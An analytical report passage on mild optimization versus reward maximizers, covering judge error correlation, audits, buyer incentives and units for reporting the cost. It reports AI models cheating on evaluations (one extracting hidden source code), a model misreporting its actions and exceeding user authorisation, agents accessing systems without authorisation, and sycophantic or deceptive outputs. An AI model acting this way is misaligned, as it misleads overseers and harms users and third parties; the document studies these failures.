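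The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's intervals leave out. METR cautions that the models got one attempt and no feedback, so better prompting or a round of revisions could remove many of the rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

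Experts can also check how a system got its score. METR (2026) did this in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The score was the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

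| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The last is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

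Someone who wanted the software written gets nothing from a run that copied the expected answer, so counting that run as a failure comes closest to measuring true utility. The 11.3-hour figure could underestimate the model's capability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. It could also be an overestimate if METR missed some cheating. A mild design that never cheats and has a horizon of 15 hours would beat GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure, but its horizon would be at least 18 times shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's if cheating counts as success.

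Expert judgement takes a lot of work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. The human part of its SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430 reviews. Outside experts also depend on the developer for access. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

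Outcomes after deployment can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. A developer could count how often customers revert a patch or report the same bug again, and training on preferences gives a model no direct way to manipulate those counts. User ratings are much less independent of that training. Chandna and colleagues, despite their doubts about the RLHF experiment, say that production systems have learned to mislead people when developers optimized for user feedback. Outcomes also arrive only after a failure has done its damage. Systems with different customers do different work, so a fair comparison would need to assign similar tasks to each system at random.

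### Limiting the effect of shared errors

One remedy is to build the judge from data that had no part in training the proxy. This removes errors that come from particular labels, but two judges with separate data can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens among language models that pick the better of two answers. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined votes contain about as much information as this number of independent judges:

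$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The errors of ten small open-weight judges had a correlation of ρ = 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about five. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. These three models come from different companies, so choosing judges from several providers isn't enough to make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

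Ignoring this dependence makes results look more certain than they are. In one comparison, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent (z = 2.03), but not when they treated each pair as one observation (z = 1.52). In one set of tasks, the choice between these two methods changed the verdict in 28% of their comparisons.

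A panel of less correlated judges can still be less accurate. Mixing frontier and open-weight models raised the effective number of judges to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. If the judges are comparing a mild design with a maximizer, those examples should include outputs from both, because the judges' shared mistakes may rarely show up on ordinary text.

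**Auditing where the proxy scores highest** can find such outputs. Suppose a tenth of a maximizer's outputs score higher than nearly anything the reference policy produces. If half of these are exploits and the rest of its outputs contain none, the overall exploit rate is 5%. A random audit of 200 outputs estimates this rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor instead samples 100 outputs from the top-scoring tenth and 100 from the remainder, then weights each group's exploit rate by its share of all outputs, the standard error is 0.5 points.

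The auditor still can't ignore the remainder, because even if a sample of 100 ordinary-looking outputs contains no exploits, the exploit rate among such outputs could be up to about 3%. An audit that checks only high scores will also find overrated outputs but miss underrated ones, which biases the comparison against the maximizer. Shen and colleagues rechecked every label for a similar reason. If they had checked only the labels a reviewer disagreed with, corrections could only have made the reviewers look better.

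An evaluator who can't measure a judge's errors may still be able to bound them. Rearranging the shared-error formula gives

$$G_V=\frac{G_J-s\,G_U}{1-s}$$

If the maximizer has more proxy reward, a measured loss from mildness is a loss of true utility only if s is below G_J/G_U. In the hundred-action example, a judge with s = 0.8 finds a loss of 0.216, so the threshold is 0.216/0.486, or 0.44. An evaluator who knew only that s was at least 0.5 could conclude that the mild design is better, even though the judge rated it worse. But if s could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the true-utility gap could range from +0.10 to −0.86, and the evaluator couldn't tell which design is better.

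For pass-or-fail judgements, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the share of right answers using the judge's true-positive rate T (the share of right answers it approves) and false-positive rate F (the share of wrong answers it approves). If the judge approves a share m of all answers, the share that are right is (m − F)/(T − F).

The programming results from Wen and colleagues show why F, the false-positive rate, needs a range. Measured F was 29.6% for the initial model and 47.9% for the trained one. Suppose 40% of programs are right both before and after training, and raters approve 90% of the right ones. Approval then rises from 54% to 65%. An evaluator who used the initial model's F for the trained model would conclude that 58% of the new programs were right, an 18-point improvement that didn't happen. Allowing F to be anywhere between 29.6% and 47.9% gives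 a range of 40% to 58%, which includes the true value. But the evaluator can only learn that F could rise that far by checking the trained model's outputs.

Detecting rare failures also requires large samples. An evaluator who sees no failures in n random outputs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean outputs, or 500 hours of rating at ten minutes each. This may be worthwhile when failures are severe, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks and destroys the value of 500 good ones halves average true utility. If the judge overlooks 45% of failures, as the best code reviewer did, the sample must be about 5,500. If the judge always misses the same failure as the proxy, no number of samples will reveal it.

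## What buyers reward and which gap decides competition

Customers rarely see a system's proxy reward or its true utility. They choose by the buyers' score, written B, which might come from a leaderboard, a week's trial, or a year of using the product. If two systems cost the same, the gap that decides sales is

$$G_B=\mathbb{E}_{\max}[B]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mild}}[B]$$

When this gap is positive, the mild design loses customers, even if it has more true utility.

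Buyers act as another judge, so the formula for shared errors also applies to them. In the hundred-action example with the exploit, buyers who share more than 64% of the proxy's error choose the maximizer, even though its true utility is 0. If that share varies evenly from 0% to 100% among buyers, 64% of them buy the quantilizer, but if they all rely on the same leaderboard, they all buy the same system.

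Competition can also make a mild design less mild without removing it. Suppose buyers share half of the proxy's error. The quantilizer with the most true utility has q = 0.14, but the one buyers score highest has q = 0.07. The second takes the exploit twice as often, and buyers give it partial credit for doing so. Its true utility is 0.836 instead of 0.873. If buyers share 80% of the error, every reduction in q increases sales, until the quantilizer becomes a maximizer.

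### When someone else bears the harm

So far, true utility has been a single number, but outcomes can differ greatly for the developer, the customer and third parties. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, note that the public is typically harmed by hazards such as disinformation, while the organisations deploying the systems may face consequences only if a court finds them liable.

Buyers who judge perfectly can therefore still choose the design with less true utility. Suppose a shop earns 4 more with a maximizing sales agent than with a mild one, but shoppers lose 10 more because the maximizer misdescribes the goods. The true-utility gap, counting both the shop and the shoppers, is 4 − 10 = −6, so the mild agent is better overall. But the shop gains 4 from the maximizer and buys it. A better audit wouldn't change this, because the shop hasn't made a mistake. It would choose the mild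 agent only if it had to bear more than 40% of the shoppers' extra loss, for instance through refunds or damages.

The developer instead wants revenue over whatever period it cares about, and that revenue can rise while customers get worse service.

### Leike's market argument

Leike's argument that a performance tax drives customers away depends on companies starting level and on nobody enforcing a common standard of alignment. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* adds that customers can switch especially easily when they buy a model through an API (an interface that lets their software call the model). Leike measures the tax by the extra computation needed to make up the lost performance, so the 10% tax that he thinks might be prohibitive is a difference in price and doesn't translate directly into a 10% lower benchmark score.

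His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It launched with more conservative safety restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors saw wider adoption. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. (Stable Diffusion, for one, was free to download.)

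Customers also notice immediately when a legitimate request is refused, but they may never discover that a persuasive answer was wrong. So even if the DALL·E 2 restrictions did drive customers away, this would show that buyers react to visible losses of true utility, not that they react to a lower proxy reward.

The assumption that competitors start with equally good models is also doubtful. A developer whose base model is 20% better can lose 10% of its performance to mild optimization and still be ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale prospectus, suggests that such differences matter commercially. It reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. The commentary attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weaker in practical use relative to rivals',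 but also mentions data-retention issues and claims of a seasonal dip. If that explanation is right, customers respond to quality, but this is not evidence about mildness.

Leike himself gives a counterexample to the claim that aligned models perform worse. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. In human evaluations on customers' prompts, even the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted with examples of the task. This is good evidence that alignment training can sell, but weak evidence for mild optimization. The base model is the reference policy and InstructGPT is the optimized system, so the comparison shows that customers liked some optimization. They weren't offered a version of InstructGPT optimized much harder against its reward model.

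Leike also exempts AI systems that do alignment research from the argument. They aren't competing for customers, so he thinks a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable, depending on how much work they have to do.

### Choices that followed the proxy

Web search provides an old but unusually clear example of commercial metrics improving as a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's Bing search engine in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful.

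The long-term goals of Bing's executives included query share and revenue per search, so a team judged on those numbers would have shipped the bug. Kohavi and colleagues expected that users would eventually leave for a competitor, as shoppers do when a store raises its prices. Their experiment couldn't show this because an A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions, fixes the number of users in each group by design. They recommended tracking how often each user comes back, since satisfied users return more often.

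If poor results had driven away an extra 2% of users each month, a 30% gain in revenue per user would have hidden the loss for 13 months, and total revenue since the change would have stayed ahead for more than two years. A developer under pressure to report good quarters could easily keep a change like that.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

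Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its A/B tests look at the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched because the users had responded well. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

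If we treat the update as the maximizer and the earlier version as the mild design, the buyers' gap before launch was positive, while by OpenAI's later judgement the true-utility gap was negative. OpenAI published no scores, so the size of both gaps is unknown. Thumbs ratings were used in both training and testing, so the buyers' score probably shared most of this error with the training reward. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It reversed the update within days, partly because of feedback from the wider public. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any customers left, so the reversal isn't evidence that the market punished the update.

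Leaderboards can mislead customers who never try the systems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a Chatbot Arena user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one. These votes determine each model's rating. Models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena also let a few providers, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test many models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred.

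This is best-of-n applied to whole models. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins just under two thirds of votes. Some of that gain could reflect real differences between variants, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that, in trials on the real site, multiple submissions helped even when the models were identical or nearly so. A mild developer who submitted one model would then look worse than a rival who submitted whichever of ten copies happened to score highest. Neither paper measured how many customers choose by the leaderboard.

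*Moloch's Bargain* goes further by training models on a simulated market. El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 members of the public, who read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages that won a majority, and in a second method also trained it to predict the comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

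The table shows results for the method that also used comments.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
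| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The rate rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons El and Zou made across both methods and every kind of harm they checked. They conclude that competitive success erodes alignment. In this experiment the proxy is the buyers' score, so a maximizer is bound to do well with these buyers, and the informative result is the change in honesty.

The effect looks larger in the abstract than in the table. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is from Llama trained on choices alone, and the deception figure is from Llama trained on comments as well. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. If each rate comes from one output per item, only the two social media changes in the table exceed two standard errors, and they go in opposite directions.

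The models also seem not to have needed dishonesty to win. If the developer of the Qwen model had withheld every social media post flagged as false and lost all of those contests, the model would still have won at least 52.7% of its contests against the untrained version. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives at least 53.3%. So a seller could have filtered out the false claims that GPT-4o detected and kept more than half of the advantage in sales, though GPT-4o may have missed some.

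Real people also preferred the trained model. In a check on Llama's sales pitches, participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They saw only descriptions and never received a product, so they had no chance to discover false claims. In one real output reported by El and Zou, for example, the model described a watch case as silicone, a detail it had invented.

They didn't test a mild design, but they cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which KL penalties reduced misalignment with some loss of performance. If buyers can see that performance but not the misalignment, such a design would struggle in this market.

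### What failures have cost developers

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over bad behaviour, having planned to launch it in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own, and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. But it was more deceptive. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it misreported what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

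This resembles a positive proxy-reward gap and a negative true-utility gap, if the proxy is finishing tasks and the goal is finishing them honestly and within bounds. We can't calculate either gap without published scores. More importantly, customers never chose between the two models. Some might have preferred the one that finished more work, particularly if the risky use of outside services mostly endangered other people. The decision shows that OpenAI thought releasing the model was worse than missing the launch, but the model could still have sold well.

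OpenAI also had reasons that didn't come from customers. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The result was probably a delay more than a total loss, since OpenAI planned to reuse the underlying base model.

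In a newer case, from 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models until it could detect misuse better, and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described earlier launch setbacks as "costly delays". He said the new delay was proactive and not a response to an incident. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that he considers six weeks significant, given the competition between American AI companies.

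*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original schedule or the delay. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. An index provider was adding the shares to its funds' benchmarks that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The prospectus is stronger evidence of a competitive disadvantage, because false statements in it carry legal risk. According to the post, Anthropic warned there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

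These delays show that a developer may give up revenue to avoid a failure. They don't test mild optimization, because a developer can delay a maximizer just as easily as a mild design.

A failure may also not lead customers to switch developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. A customer who wanted to leave one of these developers over such an incident would have had few leading developers without a similar one to switch to. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If rivals share the damage from a failure, each developer has less reason to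 prevent its own failures.

### What moves buyers towards true utility

Repeated use helps when customers can recognise a failure. If a system fails noticeably in one task out of 20, someone who tries ten tasks has a 40% chance of seeing at least one failure, and someone who tries 100 has a 99% chance. Business customers who use a system every day should therefore be harder to mislead than people voting on single answers. *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a first-hand account from a daily user of coding agents, who went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 within weeks because the newer model had stopped following instructions. This is one customer's experience, but a benchmark score wouldn't predict that kind of decision.

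Using a system doesn't help customers judge it much if they never learn that an answer was wrong. Flattery may please them for months, and the raters in the experiments on misleading answers approved most of the wrong answers even after reading the passage. Audits can reveal some of what customers miss, and customers can share the cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 500-hour audit needed to rule out a one-in-1,000 failure rate would cost $50,000, which is too much for one small business but only $50 each if 1,000 share it. The audit still has to cover both systems, and customers have to look at its results instead of a leaderboard.

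Liability is the main way to make buyers and developers count harm to third parties. In the sales-agent example, it changes the shop's choice once the shop expects to pay more than 40% of the shoppers' loss. If shoppers can recover their whole loss but only one in five sues, the shop pays 20% and still chooses the maximizer. El and Zou note that American consumer law prohibits deceptive sales practices, so some of the false pitches in their experiment could have been illegal. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could be sued over harm caused by its models.

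Low switching costs make customers follow the buyers' score faster, whether or not it is accurate. In the hundred-action example, suppose a new customer shares 80% of the proxy's error. The maximizer looks better by 0.22, so the customer buys it. After some months of use, the share falls to 30% and the quantilizer looks better by 0.46. The customer then switches if switching costs less than 0.46, and otherwise keeps the worse system. But an existing quantilizer customer who comes to share 80% of the proxy's error leaves only if switching costs less than 0.22. Low switching costs therefore help a better mild design only where customers learn from use, and make it lose customers sooner where they don't.

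### Whether competition removes mild designs

People who expect competition to remove mild designs can point out that buyers can often see a maximizer's advantages before purchase, while its failures tend to appear later or affect someone else. A developer that waits for customers to discover the difference may go out of business before it benefits. Anthropic's prospectus gives this worry some support. As *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads it, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build its successors, and that it won't slow the pace of development on its own.

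The opposite view is that safety can become a selling point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic aims to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic for customers, but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real.

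Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he offers no figures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that job candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Competition for employees is also different from competition for customers. The better argument for mild designs in a market is that if the true-utility gap is negative and the benefit goes to the customer, a mild design is the better product. Customers who use it for long enough then have a selfish reason to keep it, whether or not they value safety.

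The evidence so far supports the pessimists' view of first impressions. Bing's metrics, the GPT-4o test and the simulated shoppers all rewarded something other than what the customer needed, and all measured only short-term reactions. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that follows customers long enough to see whether they change their minds. There is little reason to expect them to when most of the harm falls on third parties.

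An experiment could decide much of this. A developer would build a maximizer and a mild design from the same base model and randomly assign customers to them at the same price. It would record the proxy reward, audit samples of both systems' outputs for true utility, ask customers which system they preferred after a short trial of each, and count how many renewed after a year. If the audits favoured the mild design but more customers renewed the maximizer, competition would be removing better products. If customers preferred the maximizer in the trial but renewed the mild design more often, the main problem for a developer selling the mild design would be surviving the first year.

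If 90% of customers renew one system and 88% renew the other, telling them apart at two standard errors takes only about 2,000 customers in each group. Large developers could do this by extending some of the A/B tests they already run. Renewals don't measure harm to outsiders, so the developer would also need to log incidents and complaints from people who aren't its customers. Comparing sales in industries with and without strict liability would show whether making customers pay for that harm changes which design they buy.

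## Units for reporting the cost

A true-utility gap of 0.25 on the illustrative best-of-n curve is hard to interpret without knowing the scale, so researchers usually convert gaps into more familiar units. The choice of unit can change which design looks better. The table shows the converted results for best-of-6 (the mild design), best-of-150 (where true utility peaks) and best-of-60,000 (the maximizer).

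| Unit | Best-of-6 | Best-of-150 | Best-of-60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Win rate over the reference policy, judged by U | 85.7% | 99.3% | 99.998% |
| Win rate over the reference policy, judged by V | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Regret against best-of-150 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Share of the attainable gain | 75% | 100% | 66% |
| Samples needed to match best-of-60,000 on U | 10,000 times as many | 400 times as many | – |
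| Samples needed to match best-of-60,000 on V | Already ahead | Already ahead | – |

The win rates judged by V assume that each policy's true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-60,000 looks best only in the rows that use the proxy.

### Win rates and regret

A *win rate* is how often one system's output beats another's on the same prompt. When the proxy is the judge, best-of-n beats a single output from the reference policy n/(n + 1) of the time. The comparison involves n + 1 outputs, one for the reference policy and n for best-of-n. They all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the reference policy wins only if its single output does. Even if the proxy's scores were random numbers, best-of-60,000 would win 99.998% of the time.

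Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate, because outputs can tie. If the proxy only marks answers right or wrong, and half of the reference policy's answers are right, the win rate can't exceed 75% for any n when ties count as half a win.

*Regret* measures how much true utility a policy π loses relative to some better policy π\*, called the comparator. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it as

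$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]$$

The true-utility gap equals the mild design's regret minus the maximizer's, because the comparator cancels in the subtraction. Everitt and colleagues use the best agent that knows the true rewards as their comparator, and it earns 0.9 per step on the board with four goal tiles. Q-learning therefore has a regret of 0.891 and the quantilizer with threshold 0.8 has a regret of 0.135, so the true-utility gap is −0.756, as before.

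Proxy win rate and regret can both be high because the proxy's errors may be rare among ordinary outputs but common among the selected ones. Suppose that 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs have equal U and V, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.1% are exploits with a U just above 1 and a V of 0. Best-of-10 almost never draws an exploit. It has a win rate of 91%, an average V of 0.90, and a regret of 0.10 against the best non-exploit output. Best-of-1,000 draws at least one exploit 63% of the time, and it selects an exploit whenever it draws one. Its win rate rises to 99.9%, but its average V falls to 0.37 and its regret rises to 0.63.

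Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, make the same point using a result from Huang and colleagues, who show that the regret of best-of-n can grow with √n times the proxy's typical error. This is a worst case on a problem constructed for the proof, and the regret will be smaller on many tasks.

Jain and colleagues study a mild design that began as a privacy measure. Their method adds random noise to the proxy's scores before picking the highest, so that the outputs reveal less about the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to soft best-of-n. They also calculate what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit, if the proxy's errors are normal with standard deviation σᵣ and the noise has scale σ:

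$$\text{win rate}\to\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{inflation}\to\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If σᵣ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the win rate approaches 92% and the inflation approaches 2. The calculation treats all outputs as equally good, so the design wins 92% of comparisons on the proxy without being any better than the reference policy.

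Regret has the advantage of counting too much mildness and too little in the same unit. Ignoring constant factors and the effect of having finitely many samples, Jain and colleagues bound the regret of their noisy method by

$$\sigma C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma}+\varepsilon\sqrt C$$

Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, and C = 1 + χ² measures how far the comparator is from the reference policy. The bound's first term is the loss from using the proxy too little, and the second is the loss from exploiting its errors. With ε = 0.35 and C = 2, the bound reaches its minimum of 1.48 at σ ≈ 0.25. Doubling or halving σ raises the bound to 1.73.

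A large regret isn't necessarily caused by mildness. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that samples from the reference policy and scores the samples with an imperfect proxy will have a regret of at least ¼ε√C on some problem. If the comparator always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in 100, then C is 100, and with ε = 0.1 this minimum is 0.25. Measuring the cost of mildness therefore still requires comparing two designs that use the same proxy.

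Win rates can also hide a real loss when the judge is good. Jain and colleagues had a separate, stronger reward model compare outputs with those of a small base model on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Best-of-n won about 92% of the time and the noisy version about 89%, with little change between 64 and 4,096 candidates. They conclude that privacy came "at no meaningful utility cost", since most of the differences are within the error bars. However, best-of-n had the higher win rate in all 12 of their comparisons between the two methods, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. These comparisons share the same prompts, so they aren't independent evidence, but a small real loss seems more likely than none.

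The loss also looks smaller than it is because both designs beat the same weak opponent about nine times in ten. If the judge's scores are roughly normal with equal spread, win rates of 92.1% and 89.4% against that opponent imply that best-of-n would beat its noisy version about 57% of the time. An evaluator interested in the difference between two designs should compare them directly.

### Share of the attainable gain

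Another option is to report the share of the possible improvement over the reference policy, as in the earlier table of simulated tasks:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{design}}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[V]}{V_{\text{best}}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[V]}$$

On the illustrative curve, best-of-6 gets 75% of the possible gain in true utility and best-of-60,000 gets 66%. These percentages don't depend on an arbitrary scale, and they show both that the mild design beats the maximizer and that it misses a quarter of the gain.

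These percentages are relative to a best value of 1.00, the most that best-of-n can reach with this proxy. If V itself picks the best of 60,000 outputs and that output's value is used instead, the percentages drop to 17% and 15%, mostly because the proxy is poor.

The share also becomes unreliable when there is little to gain. Jain and colleagues report that their second private method recovered 84% to 98% of a non-private method's improvement on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. For one reward model, the share was 95%, which is a gain of 0.81 divided by a gain of 0.85. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.9, so neither can be distinguished from zero. On a harder set of problems with a different base model, the same calculation gives −0.42 divided by 0.01, or −4,200%.

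Ordinary best-of-n beat the non-private method in a third of the settings tested, so the non-private method isn't an upper bound either. A paper that reports shares should therefore also give the two differences used to calculate each share, with their errors.

### Compute needed to catch up

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike measures the tax as extra computation at inference time, when the model produces answers. A model that always has to run best-of-2 to recover its lost performance has a 100% tax. Running best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks is a 40% tax by Leike's calculation, though it would be 30% if the original answer counted as one of the four. This unit is appealing because it can be converted into money.

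If a developer scores the three designs on the proxy, best-of-6 needs 10,000 times as many samples to match best-of-60,000, a tax of about a million percent. On true utility, best-of-6 is already ahead of best-of-60,000 and would still be ahead if it dropped to best-of-5, so the tax is about −17%. Against best-of-150, the tax is positive even on true utility, at 2,400%, because best-of-6 needs 25 times as many samples. This 25-fold increase in computation is the same shortfall as a loss of a quarter of the attainable gain, but it sounds far worse because additional samples bring steeply diminishing returns.

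The unit works only when more computation improves performance, which stops being true past the peak. For example, best-of-60,000 has lower true utility than best-of-6, and matching it would require cutting the number of samples to about 22,000, since adding more would only make things worse. If a rival's system has a true utility of 1.15, no number of samples selected by this proxy will match it. The developer should then report that the target is out of reach rather than invent a percentage.

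Leike's unit is safer for methods whose true utility doesn't fall as samples increase. Huang and colleagues propose one such method, InferenceTimePessimism. It ignores outputs whose proxy score is below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. They prove that extra samples no longer cause overoptimization beyond a point that depends on the strength of this restraint, but true utility can still level off below the target.

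Sample counts are also more informative than KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 10 nats for n = 60,000. The formula is accurate when repeated outputs are unlikely, which requires n² times the probability of the most common output to be far below 1. That may hold for long texts, but it won't for the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

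Inference computation leaves out what the developer spends beforehand. Leike counts this spending separately, and guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. For a mild design, it would include judging enough outputs to decide where to stop. A report that gives a cost as a percentage also needs to state what it is a percentage of. If alignment research costs 1% of a new system's development, a 1,000% tax on that research raises it to only 11%.

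### Spread and rare failures

All of these units can be computed from averages, which can hide the difference between a design that is always mediocre and one that usually works but sometimes fails completely. The gridworld quantilizer, for example, averaged 0.765 but earned almost nothing in about 15 runs out of 100. A design that earned exactly 0.75 every time would have a slightly lower average, but many users would prefer it.

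A *lower quantile* shows the difference. The 10th percentile, which 90% of runs reach or exceed, is 0.75 for the steady design and about 0 for the quantilizer. The average of the worst 20% of runs is 0.75 for the steady design and about 0.23 for the quantilizer.

The average of the worst cases is better than a quantile for measuring rare disasters, which a quantile may miss entirely. In the earlier example, a design fails once in 1,000 tasks, and each failure destroys the value of 500 good tasks. If a good task is worth 1, the design's 1st percentile is 1, as if it never failed, while the average of its worst 1% is about −49. But an evaluator who tests the design on 1,000 random tasks has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, in which case both measures would equal 1. Evaluators therefore have to report the number of tasks tested alongside the result.

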